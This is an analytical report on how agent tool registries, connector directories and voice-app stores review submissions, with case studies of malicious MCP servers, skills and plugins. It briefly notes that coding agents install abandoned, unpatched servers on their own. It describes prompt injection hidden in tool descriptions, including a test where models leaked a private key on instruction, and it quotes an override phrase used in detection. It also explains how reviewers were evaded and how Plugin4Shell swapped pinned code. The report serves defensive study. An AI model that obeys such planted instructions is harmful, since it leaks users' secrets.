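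Another campaign used fake copies of popular Claude Code skills to install a password stealer on Windows. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the campaign had been running since July, and that one copy was still on Skills.sh in late November after passing three security scans. Passing several scans can be weak evidence of safety if the scanners miss most malware. In ClawHub's data, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while static analysis flagged 26 and SkillSpector 14, so a pass from either of the last two was very little evidence that a skill was free of malware.

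## MCP server registries: open listing, private catalogues and honest but vulnerable servers

The official registry of MCP servers holds only a short description of each server, whereas ClawHub hosts its skills. The registry also leaves security checks to others. Researchers have examined tens of thousands of servers from public catalogues and have so far found many with unintended security flaws and few built to do harm.

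### How the official registry works

The MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. According to Model Context Protocol, which documents it, a server reaches users in five steps:

1. A developer publishes the server's code on npm, PyPI or a similar package registry, or runs the server at a public web address.
2. The developer writes a description file with the server's name, its location and the instructions for starting it.
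3. The developer proves control of the GitHub account or domain in the server's name, such as io.github.maria/weather or com.example/weather.
4. The Registry adds the description to a public list.
5. Marketplaces copy the list, perhaps once an hour, and add their own ratings or checks. Agent applications are supposed to read from these marketplaces and not from the Registry itself.

Nobody can edit the description of a published server version, according to the Model Context Protocol FAQ, but the program it describes can still change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, servers set to one exact version still silently pulled in new dependencies.

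A server's domain can also expire, and whoever buys it could offer tools to any agent that still connects to it. OX Security, which sells software protection, found expired domains among the 15,465 public MCP servers it surveyed in 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). OX also found no vetting by the marketplaces. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) covers the same survey.

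The Registry's maintainers chose not to check code. Before the launch, Socket quoted one maintainer, Tadas Antanavicius, as saying that the Registry would leave source code to the package registries because it would not host any. He also said that the maintainers would postpone scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions. That was a reasonable way to start a small volunteer project, but npm, which the Registry relies on for many servers, also publishes packages without reviewing them first.

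*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted and leave the description readable. Each marketplace then has to notice the change and drop the server from its own list.

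### Curated catalogues built on the open list

This arrangement separates listing from curation. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the Registry as a shared source from which others build narrower catalogues. A marketplace for one assistant might list only servers that suit its users, and a company with strict privacy rules might run a private catalogue for its staff. Developers have to publish only once, and catalogues can differ in how strict they are. SafeDep, a security company, says one reason for these catalogues is the amount of unchecked data in the official list.

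The weakness is that each party can assume another has done the checking. Under its moderation policy, the Registry relies on other catalogues, including GitHub's, for closer moderation. GitHub launched its catalogue with servers from established companies, including Dynatrace and HashiCorp, and this choice of publishers was the catalogue's main protection at the start. A well-known company is unlikely to publish a password stealer, but it can still make programming mistakes. GitHub also planned to show servers from the official list automatically, which would make its catalogue larger and less selective.

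Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, checks different things. Developers submit servers to its catalogue for review, and Docker can build a server from its source code, sign the result and attach a record of how it was built. The user then gets the program Docker built, running in a container that limits which files on the computer it can reach. These measures make it hard for an attacker to swap the file, as happened with Cursor's copy of the Claude Code extension. They help much less if the server misuses an email account the user has connected, because the server needs that access to work.

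### Few suspicious descriptions, many vulnerable servers

The best evidence for treating malicious servers and vulnerable servers as separate problems comes from *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025). In mid-2025, before the official registry opened, Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six catalogues. They analysed servers from four of these (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP), which mostly link to code on GitHub.

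Their software flagged tool descriptions that contained phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" or labels designed to catch a model's attention. It also searched the code for places where a tool's input reaches a dangerous operation, such as one that runs the input as code.

The software could analyse about 31,000 entries, some of which were probably duplicates. It found exploitable flaws in 833 (2.7%) and suspicious descriptions in 18 (0.06%). Most of the 18 were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server that teaches people about attacks. Five came from developers who apparently meant no harm. One of these developers wrote, in the description of a tool that lists emails, that the agent should use another tool to remove a message from the inbox.

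The 18 are not a count of malicious servers, though. An attacker could avoid the listed phrases by writing politely, and the software didn't look for malicious code behind an innocent description. Malicious descriptions can be effective. In a test by Li and Gao, the description of an addition tool told the agent to read the user's private login key and pass it along as a note. Claude Sonnet 4 complied in all five trials in the editor Cursor, while GPT-4o complied in one of five in the editor Windsurf. Newer models may resist better.

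The figure for vulnerable servers is more reliable. Li and Gao checked 41 of them by hand and confirmed that 37 were vulnerable. MCP Store had the lowest rate of vulnerable servers (1.2%, against 4.4% for mcp.so), and they suggest it may vet its entries better. But MCP Store also had the most empty entries and the most entries without instructions, which careful vetting should have removed.

They also found 516 listings that an attacker could have hijacked by registering an abandoned GitHub account name, the same weakness that Holzbauer and colleagues later found in skills. A reviewer would not have caught this when the servers were first listed, because the original developers still held the names.

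Other studies give very different rates, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Servers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 | Exploitable code flaws | 2.7% |
| TrendAI | 9,695 | Any flaw beyond a missing login | 23% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222, all in Python | At least one weakness found by code analysis | 86% |
| Study cited by Schipper | 64,611 collected | Anything that existing scanners call risky | 97% |

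*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) counted known types of weakness, many of which an attacker might never be able to use. The study in the last row concluded that the scanners' signals were unreliable. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) contrasts that study's 97% with Schipper's own scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

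### Flaws that appear when tools work together

A server can also be dangerous even when each of its tools looks safe. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool blocks dangerous commands, such as those that delete files. An attacker who can influence the agent gets it to write a blocked command into a file with the second tool, then run the file with the first.

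The researchers built software to find both kinds of flaw and ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. They assumed that the servers were honest, so the results cover only unintentional flaws. In a sample of 100 servers, the software reported 150 flaws, and the researchers reproduced 124 of them (83%) on an isolated machine. Nineteen of the 124, from nine servers, required a chain of tools.

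The software produced 27,123 reports across all the servers. The sample doesn't support an estimate that 83% of these, or about 22,000, are real flaws. It had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full set. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all reports about tool chains, but none of the tool-chain reports in the sample. Zha and colleagues also say that the total doesn't measure how common vulnerabilities are.

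The comparison of scanners matters more for curation. On the same 100 servers, the widely used code checker Semgrep made 141 reports, 27 of them real, and Tencent's scanner made 191, 70 of them real. Cisco's made two, both wrong, partly because it looks for mismatches between a tool's description and its code. A catalogue's operator could truthfully advertise that every server is scanned and still miss nearly all of these flaws.

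None of these studies counted victims. An attacker usually needs a way to make the agent call a flawed tool with harmful inputs, for instance through indirect prompt injection. A flaw in a server that reads only its owner's files may never cause harm.

### Live servers without a login

An attacker can connect directly to a remote server that doesn't authenticate callers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a common sign-in method that lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password.

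That figure overstates how many servers were open to anyone, because some of the 380 required a fixed token or another key. The tests also left out 226 servers, some because they refused the first contact and others because they were offline or answered in the wrong format. If all 226 had used OAuth, the share without it would be 59%. A more useful figure comes from one of Padilla's scans, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials.

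The danger of a server that requires no login depends on what its tools can do. A public weather service, for example, may be harmless. Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run system commands without a login, and also verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand. In one case, a document server would fetch any web address it received, including an internal address where its cloud provider keeps access credentials. An attacker could have used this against the server's operator without going through an agent.

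The set of available servers also changed quickly. Three days after one scan, 193 of its 464 servers (42%) no longer responded. Some may have been offline only temporarily, but a catalogue that had reviewed all of them at the time of the scan would already have been badly out of date.

### Popularity and verification badges

Users who can't inspect a server may look at how many people like it or whether a catalogue has verified it. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* tested whether these signs point to fewer flaws, using data on 9,695 servers collected from GitHub and three other directories between November 2025 and March 2026. TrendAI belongs to Trend Micro, which sells protection for AI systems. The researchers found flaws other than a missing login in 2,259 servers. The average number of flaws hardly varied with GitHub stars, the site's equivalent of likes, or with how actively a project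 was developed. Verified servers had nearly as many flaws as unverified ones.

This is good evidence against treating a badge as a security check, but weaker evidence that badges are useless. Directories verify different things, and some confirm only who owns the server, which has little to do with the quality of its code. The averages may also cover only servers with at least one flaw, so they may not show whether verified servers are more often free of flaws. Popular servers may also have more features, and so more room for flaws.

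TrendAI labels 185 prompt injection problems "malicious behavior", but the label refers to their possible effect, not the developers' intent. One tool, for analysing trades, could have changed an agent's behaviour, but nothing suggests that its developer intended this.

Stars are even less useful for detecting malice, because attackers can fake them. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that were disguised as helpers for cryptocurrency traders and installed a password stealer on Windows. The security company Apiiro found that 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the attackers' projects looked fake. One of those projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. In a test, the malware started before the agent had called any tool, so an approval prompt would have come too late.

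The malware replaced copied wallet addresses with the attackers' own. The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900, though some of that money may have come from other sources. Apiiro did not report the number of victims.

### postmark-mcp

The first widely reported malicious MCP server was a copy of a legitimate one from Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Postmark had published its server's code on GitHub, and in September 2025 an unrelated developer copied it and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

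Koi, which discovered the change, estimated that 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Nobody has confirmed those assumptions, but even a few companies' emails could include password resets and invoices. The agent would have reported each message as sent, with no sign of a problem.

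A review of the first version would have found working, harmless code. Checking the publisher's identity might have raised suspicion, because the package used Postmark's name but didn't come from Postmark. The official registry's naming rule would have helped a little by preventing the impostor from publishing under Postmark's domain. But the impostor could still have used a personal GitHub name, and a user would have had to notice the difference.

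Reviewing updates would probably have caught the attack, since an unfamiliar address in the function that sends email is easy to spot when comparing two versions. Koi published its findings about eight days after the malicious release, so waiting seven days before installing new versions would have prevented most of the exposure.

### The flaw in Smithery's hosting

Smithery lists MCP servers and also hosts many of them. A developer submits a code repository, and Smithery builds the server and puts it online. This spares thousands of small developers from managing their own machines, a job that Padilla's results suggest many do badly.

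In June 2025 researchers at GitGuardian, a company that finds leaked passwords and keys, discovered a mistake in Smithery's build process. A settings file in each repository specified which folder to build from, and Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the repository. The researchers named a folder outside it and retrieved files from the build machine.

One file contained a key to Smithery's account with its cloud provider. The key had far more access than the build needed, and an attacker could have used it to control more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. The researchers showed that they could run commands on a server and read the traffic it received, which included a user's key for another service. Smithery fixed the flaw within days of their report, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

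Reviewing the individual servers could not have prevented this, because their own code was not at fault. Central hosting can still be safer on average, because one professional team will probably fix problems faster than 3,000 hobbyists. But it makes thousands of servers vulnerable to the same mistake, so a catalogue that hosts its entries also needs outside checks of its own systems.

### What a review before listing would have caught

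| Problem | Would a review before listing have caught it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a tool description | Yes, if the wording was obvious | Checking the description again when it changes |
| A coding flaw in one tool | Often, with a good scanner and a person to confirm the results | Requiring a fix within a set time |
| A flaw that needs several tools | Only if the reviewer tested the tools together | Limits on what the agent may run |
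| A powerful live server without a login | Yes, with a single test call | Repeating the test |
| Abandoned accounts and expired domains | No | Regular checks of who controls the name |
| postmark-mcp | Perhaps, through the borrowed name | Reviewing every update |
| Smithery's hosting flaw | No | Auditing the host |
| Fake trading servers on GitHub | Probably, but the victims did not use a reviewed catalogue | Letting agents run only approved servers |

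The last row also applies to honest servers, because agents can bypass catalogues without an attacker's involvement. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing.

Scanning for coding flaws is cheap, but confirming them takes many hours of human work. Zha and colleagues estimate that the first stage of their analysis, which matches each tool to its code, would cost $631 for all 90,200 tools. If a person needed half an hour to check each of the 27,123 reports, checking them all would take about 13,600 hours, or more than seven years for one full-time reviewer. The volunteers who maintain the official registry could hardly take that on. At the same rate of reports per server, a company with a private catalogue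 of 50 servers would have about 134 to check, which one person could do in less than two weeks.

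## Reviewed directories run by assistant makers: Alexa, ChatGPT and Claude

The MCP Registry leaves security checks to others, including the companies that make AI assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI check connectors before listing them in the Claude and ChatGPT directories. Amazon and Google reviewed voice apps in much the same way some years earlier, and researchers tested those reviews by submitting apps that should have failed.

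### Rule-breaking apps on Alexa and Google Assistant

Amazon calls the add-ons for its Alexa voice assistant "skills", but they are small apps, not folders of instructions for an agent. Google called its version "actions". Both work much like a remote connector. The developer tells the platform which phrases the app responds to and what information it expects. The code that produces the answers runs on a server the developer controls, so a reviewer can talk to the app but can't read its code.

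For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 234 Alexa apps and 381 Google apps between April 2019 and July 2020. Each app broke one of 55 content or privacy rules. Some promoted alcohol or tobacco. A travel app asked for the user's passport number, and interactive stories asked children for their names. The researchers made the violations easy to find. Many of the apps gave a single answer and closed, and the stories asked for personal information in their opening sentence.

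| | Alexa, general | Alexa, children's | Google, general | Google, children's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 115 | 119 | 201 | 180 |
| Eventually approved | 115 (100%) | 119 (100%) | 104 (52%) | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 apps (82%) on the first attempt and rejected the other 41, mostly over privacy policies. The researchers then added a counter that delayed the offending response until, for example, after the fifth session. Thirty-eight of the 41 passed on the second attempt, and the last three passed after further attempts. The final approval rate of 100% is a better guide than the 82% to how Amazon's review treated determined developers rather than careless ones. Google still rejected 233 apps after the researchers tried the same method.

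The counter worked because reviewers usually heard fewer than three responses from each app. Other failures are harder to excuse. Cheng and colleagues submitted 20 Alexa apps from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all 20 that day. Amazon's testers gave a full name to a children's app that asked for one, then approved the app even though the developer's form said it collected no personal information. Amazon twice rejected an app containing hate speech, for different stated reasons, then approved it with the same content.

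The 234 Alexa apps were not independent tests, because many shared a template and the researchers resubmitted some general apps as children's apps. Most of the violations were also much less serious than stealing a password.

A store with a lenient review can still contain mostly compliant apps. Cheng and colleagues tried 755 children's apps already on Alexa, not chosen at random, and found that 31 (4%) broke a rule. In *SkillDetective*, Young, Liao and colleagues later used software to test far more apps and found violations in 6,079 of 54,055 Alexa apps (11%) and 175 of 5,583 Google apps (3%). Most developers had no reason to break the rules, so most apps would have complied even if the review had stopped nobody. A low number of bad entries in a directory is therefore weak evidence that its review works.

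### Apps that changed after approval

Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, collected details of 90,194 Alexa apps from the stores of seven countries. They also published their own apps to look for gaps in Amazon's review. After Amazon approved one of these, a trip planner, they changed the code on their server so that the app asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to send the itinerary by text message.

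Amazon required a new review if a developer changed the phrases or types of information an app could recognise, but not if the server's code changed. An attacker could therefore include a request for a phone number in the original submission and leave it unused until after approval. Apps normally needed the user's permission, given through a prompt, to get a phone number from Alexa, but they could avoid the prompt by asking for the number aloud. Lentzsch and colleagues found 166 live apps that asked aloud for details such as a name, phone number or location. Many probably had an honest purpose, but 99 had no privacy policy.

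The researchers also published apps under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings. Amazon objected when they tried to use Philips, which suggests that the outcome depended on who reviewed the submission.

Even a careful user could have trouble choosing the right app. In the US store, 9,948 apps shared their spoken name with another app, including 81 called "space facts". When a user said a shared name, Alexa picked one of the apps automatically. Lentzsch and colleagues published two apps with the same name, and Alexa opened the newer one, which asked for more personal information, on all three accounts they tried. Still, they found no substantial malicious use of similar names in the store.

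*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that the design of these platforms had made certification "seemingly intractable", and warns that developers of other assistants were looking to the platforms for norms. Today's remote connectors have the same basic design, with the code on the developer's server.

The pass rates are out of date. Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added more checks, and an operator can now use a language model to read every tool description. No well-known study has repeated the experiment on the Claude or ChatGPT directory. In the nearest recent equivalent, AIR got a harmless test skill past several scanners, but that was a single skill, and it went into skill marketplaces rather than either directory.

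### How Anthropic's directory works

According to Anthropic, anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a connector to its directory. Unlike the MCP Registry, the directory doesn't require technical proof that the submitter owns the connector's domain. Developers can't apply for the closer review that turns a Community connector into a Verified one. Anthropic's systems select connectors for that review if they seem highly useful.

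Concentrating human effort on useful connectors makes sense because a harmful connector does more damage if many people use it. But a connector may gain many users before anyone tests it by hand. The functional test for Verified connectors could also miss a harmful server like postmark-mcp, which did send its users' emails as expected. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform".

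Anthropic bans hidden, obfuscated and encoded instructions, so a person who reads a tool's description should be able to see what it tells the model to do. It also bans items that direct Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from an outside source. ClawHub's money-radar skill, which had agents load product recommendations from its publisher's server, would probably have broken this rule and Anthropic's ban on paid product placement. Connectors may not extract Claude's memory or chat history, interfere with its use of other tools, or transfer money or cryptocurrency.

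A submission also fails if a single tool can both read and change data. The developer must label each tool as read-only or as able to modify or delete data. According to Anthropic, Claude can run read-only tools without the user's approval each time, but destructive ones always require it. The developer's labels therefore affect security.

Suppose a connector has a "search notes" tool with a read-only label, but its server secretly saves every search. The tool could run without a permission prompt, and a reviewer who tested it would see only the correct search results. Data can leave the conversation even when a read-only label is truthful, because the server receives whatever the model includes in the request.

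Once a connector is in the directory, its developer can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without resubmitting the connector. Anthropic has a reviewer approve edits to the listing, including the tool names shown there, so the listing could omit a tool that the server already offers. In the July 2026 version of *Manage your listing after publishing*, Anthropic told developers that there was "no scheduled re-review" of changes to a server. Anthropic has since dropped that wording, and in its directory policy it promises ongoing reviews without giving a frequency.

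Anthropic treats plugins differently. A plugin is a bundle that can include skills, connectors and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in an agent's work. When a developer updates a listed plugin, the directory repeats the original security scan on the new version. If that version fails, users keep getting the last one that passed. The directory can do this because it can inspect a plugin's files.

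### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI opened its ChatGPT directory to outside developers on December 17, 2025, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) reported. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced its app directory with a plugin directory, which ChatGPT shares with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An OpenAI plugin can contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the process for one that connects to a server:

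1. The developer verifies their identity as an individual or a business. OpenAI rejects plugins published under an unverified name.
2. The developer places a code on the server's domain to prove control of it.
3. OpenAI scans the server's tools and any skills in the package.
4. The developer supplies a test account, five requests the plugin should handle, three it should not carry out, and a video demonstration.
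5. OpenAI reviews the submission, and the developer can publish it once approved.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* states that OpenAI "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a person may not examine every plugin. A reviewer who runs only the eight test cases the developer supplies will see only the behaviour the developer has prepared for them, a weakness that the Alexa experiments exposed. Adding requests the developer can't predict would make the test much stronger.

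OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* address many of the same issues as Anthropic's rules. Descriptions must match what a tool does. They may not contain instructions, even encoded ones, that seek secrets, conceal behaviour, override ChatGPT's safeguards or direct unauthorised transfers of data. They also may not persuade the model to choose one plugin over another. Plugins may not collect passwords, payment card data, protected health information or government identity numbers.

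OpenAI doesn't accept plugins that are mainly unofficial links to someone else's service. Anthropic has a similar rule, but OpenAI's identity and domain checks should make impersonation harder. Anthropic is more explicit about instructions fetched from outside, while OpenAI's closest rule bans general-purpose tools that look up and run operations reviewers have not seen individually. OpenAI also keeps plugins with hooks out of its public directory.

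The two companies differ most in how they handle updates. OpenAI scans each published server daily and compares its tool definitions with the approved ones. A definition includes the tool's description, inputs and labels. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks. If a developer changes an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes.

OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server's code. Suppose a plugin has a tool called "send email" that takes an address, a subject and a message. If the developer changes the server so that it also sends a copy of each message to a stranger, the definition stays the same and the daily comparison detects nothing. The server could also start returning results that contain hidden instructions for the model. OpenAI might discover either change through user reports or further investigation, but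 not by comparing tool definitions.

| | Alexa, as tested around 2020 | Claude connectors | ChatGPT plugins with a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | Well-known company names often accepted without proof | Contact details and confirmed control of endpoints | Verified person or business, plus proof of domain control |
| Before listing | Short conversation with the app | Automated scan; functional tests for Verified | Automated checks, then review with supplied test cases |
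| Change to the described functions | New review | No resubmission | Held until it passes automated checks |
| Change to the server's code only | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

Amazon and OpenAI both check changes to what an app claims to do, so in this respect OpenAI's system is closer to Alexa's than Anthropic's is. None of the three companies checks new server code before it takes effect. They could require developers to hand over their code for the directory to host, but a company such as Dropbox could hardly move its whole service onto a competitor's machines.

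### Changes to connectors over six weeks

From mid-May to the end of June 2026, the security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live on Claude and ChatGPT. Its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
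| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began giving the model general instructions | 283 |
| New permissions requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed their endpoints | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |

The 21 connectors that gained write tools, 16 on ChatGPT and five on Claude, make up only 0.8% of the total, but this change affects security the most. Suppose an agent reads a document containing a hidden instruction to email its contents to an attacker. If every connector can only read, the agent cannot send the email. If one of them later gains a tool for sending messages, the same instruction could cause a leak, even though the user has installed nothing new.

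PromptArmor's examples are mostly established companies adding features, and a change alone is not evidence of malice. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24, including four that could delete or overwrite data, and Slack's went from 14 to 32. The 283 connectors that began giving the model instructions did so mostly because ChatGPT had introduced a new field for this purpose. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors for changes, so it benefits if customers find ordinary product updates alarming.

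The headline rate of one change every nine minutes also seems overstated. It implies about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the itemised changes add up to fewer than 4,000, or roughly one every 15 minutes. A few companies made many of the changes. The 18 most active made about 1,900, according to PromptArmor's chart, and Zscaler, a security company, added 122 tools in one day.

The 37% is more useful to someone relying on a review. A company that had examined all 2,517 connectors in mid-May would have had more than a third of its assessments at least partly out of date by July. Many of the changes would have been harmless, but someone would have had to check them to know. PromptArmor could see only the changes that servers announced, so the 37% excludes unannounced changes to their code.

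The study ended before OpenAI launched its plugin directory in July, so it can't show how many of these changes OpenAI's current checks would hold back. Those checks test whether a new tool meets the rules, and an ordinary tool for sending messages probably would. But a user who was comfortable with a read-only connector might not want it to be able to send messages.

### No public malware rate

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a malware rate in its public pages on directory review. Nor do they report there how many submissions they reject as malicious, how many connectors they remove after listing, or how long a harmful one typically stays available. Outside researchers can't easily estimate these figures because they can't read a remote connector's code.

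The lack of a figure doesn't show that these directories are safe or unsafe. The strongest reason to expect a low rate is that many connectors belong to well-known companies, which have customers and reputations to lose. But this reflects who applies more than how well the review works.

Anthropic already has some of the data it would need to calculate a rate, because it tells each developer how many Claude accounts used at least one of their connector's tools in the past 30 days. It could use these records to calculate the share of accounts that had used a connector it later removed for malicious behaviour. This would be similar to Google's measure of phones with a harmful app from Google Play, but it would miss any malicious connector that nobody had discovered.

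### Plugin4Shell

Plugins should be easier to protect than connectors because their files can stay fixed after review. On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw that showed this protection could fail on the user's computer. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the flaw affected the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

Developers usually keep a plugin's files in a repository managed by the program Git. Each saved version, called a commit, has an identifier calculated from its contents, so changing even one character gives the new version a different identifier. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can record the identifier of the commit it reviewed, which developers call pinning.

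The attack worked in this way:

1. A marketplace reviewed a plugin and pinned the approved commit.
2. An attacker gained control of the plugin's repository, or had owned it from the start.
3. The attacker arranged the repository so that a request for the approved commit led to malicious code. In one variant, this involved a branch, or named line of development, whose name looked like a commit identifier.
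4. The agent requested the approved commit but didn't check that it had received it.
5. The agent installed the malicious code, which ran with the user's access rights. The user did not have to click anything.

The agent can fix this by comparing the identifier of the code it received with the one the marketplace approved. A marketplace can block the branch variant by accepting only repositories on sites that forbid such names, which in practice means GitHub. But this doesn't stop the variant that affected Gemini CLI, so AIR told users to update their agents.

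AIR's claim that millions of agents were vulnerable refers to potential exposure, not to victims. An attacker also had to control the repository of a plugin that people already used. That obstacle is real but can evidently be overcome, since AIR had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 skills through their repositories, which it said affected 134,000 agents.

AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, and said in the same post that customers using them were safe. It also called Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to accept because the flaw in Smithery's hosting, discovered more than a year earlier, could have given an attacker control of thousands of MCP servers. But AIR is right that better review could not have prevented Plugin4Shell. Even if reviewers had examined the approved version perfectly, the user would still have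 received a different one, as happened when an attacker replaced the Claude Code extension in Cursor's cache.

Some plugins lack even this imperfect protection. In August, Red Hat (2026) warned that updates to Claude Code plugins were not verified, and that a user who reinstalled a plugin would get whatever was then on its main branch. AIR, however, describes marketplaces that pin plugins to a reviewed commit. Both accounts can be true if pinning varies by marketplace. A user would then need to know both whether the marketplace pins its plugins and whether the agent checks the result.

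### Approval by an organisation's administrators

On company plans, a connector usually needs approval from the company's own administrators as well as from the directory's reviewers. The administrators keep an allowlist of the connectors or plugins that staff may use. Anthropic describes three steps for Claude connectors. An owner of the company's account adds the connector for the organisation, then decides which groups can have it. Each employee normally signs in to the outside service before Claude can use it, though some connectors let the company grant access centrally.

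Administrators can also limit what a connector does. They can allow a tool, require approval for each use or block it. A company could, for instance, let Claude search email but not send it. These restrictions apply to the whole organisation, and employees can't override them. Anthropic advises companies to start with read-only access for the groups that need a connector, then allow writing once a workflow requires it and the person responsible for data risks has agreed.

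ChatGPT has similar controls. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that administrators control plugin installation separately from access to the apps inside a plugin, so an employee may have a plugin but be unable to use its link to the company's files. As of July 2026, OpenAI kept plugins and their apps off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers, so nobody could use one until an administrator had turned it on.

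Administrators have an advantage over a directory's reviewers because they know what the company needs. Anthropic can't reject every connector that can delete files, since some customers want one, but a hospital's administrator can reasonably decide that nobody there wants one. Even if nobody recognises malware, a short allowlist reduces the number of installs that could go wrong, and read-only access reduces the harm if one does.

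Administrators are less likely to catch a malicious connector that the directory has missed. They can't read the server's code either, and they may treat a Verified label as proof that someone else has. Suppose the directory approves 10% of the malicious connectors it receives. If administrators independently rejected half of those, 5% would reach employees, but if they approved every connector with a Verified label, all 10% would.

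Companies also have to deal with connectors that change after approval. If a company has allowed 50 connectors and they change as often as those in PromptArmor's study, about 18 will have changed within six weeks. Blocking all of a connector's write tools as a category should protect the company better than blocking them one by one, because the block should also cover write tools that the developer adds later, provided the developer labels them correctly.

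People with individual accounts have no administrator to make these decisions. Claude may suggest a connector to them during a task, when they are probably thinking more about finishing it than about what the connector can access.

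## How the cases compare, and what carries over to agent tools

Attackers reached users by much the same routes in all nine cases, whether the catalogue held phone apps or skills. The table's last column rates how well reviewing new items protects against each route. These ratings are judgements, since none of the cases was a controlled experiment.

| Route | Control that acts on it | Strongest evidence | Effect of reviewing new items |
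|---|---|---|---|
| New malicious listing | Review before listing | Google removed half of the malicious Chrome extensions it detected within 25 minutes of their creation | Large |
| Impersonation | Proof of identity; blocks on lookalike names | Strangers can't add packages to Debian, while counterfeits kept appearing on Open VSX | Large, if the operator checks names |
| Publisher takeover | Safer logins; review or delay of updates | Malicious updates to Cyberhaven and Nx Console passed the stores' checks; a one-day wait would have avoided the axios attack | Small |
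| Post-approval change | Hosting the files; checking every version | An approved Alexa app began asking for phone numbers after a change on its server | Small |
| Vulnerable item | Code analysis, with a person to confirm the results | Verified MCP servers had nearly as many flaws as unverified ones | Small |
| Harmful content reaching an approved tool | Limits on the agent; models that resist hidden instructions | No catalogue has measured it | Unknown, probably close to none |

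Review is most effective against the first two routes because the reviewer can see the malicious code or the borrowed name before deciding. The attacker is usually a stranger with no track record and has to start again after each rejection. Repeated attacks are also easier to recognise, as with the ClawHavoc skills.

A reviewer has less to find on the other routes. After a takeover, the publisher's record is genuine. A later change hasn't happened yet at the time of review, a coding flaw takes skill to spot, and harmful content in an email never goes through the catalogue.

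A competent review can have a large effect, but not every review is competent. Amazon, for example, eventually approved all 234 of the rule-breaking Alexa apps that researchers submitted. Part of Google Play's advantage over other Android stores also probably comes from who publishes there. The first two routes account for most malicious items but not necessarily for most of the harm. On npm, nearly all the download exposure came from hijacked packages.

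### What is different about agent tools

A tool's description can influence which tool an agent picks, whereas a phone app can't influence whether the phone opens it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A connector's text can also affect what the agent does with everything else it is working with. PromptArmor gives the example of Aleph, whose connector contains an instruction to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. The purpose is probably innocent, but the feedback could contain confidential material the user was working on.

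Because many tools run on their developers' servers, a reviewer may not know which companies receive the data. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to use a second AI service. *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (Antipov, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that connected services process data on their own infrastructure and under their own rules. A customer's choice of region for Claude's computing doesn't apply to these services.

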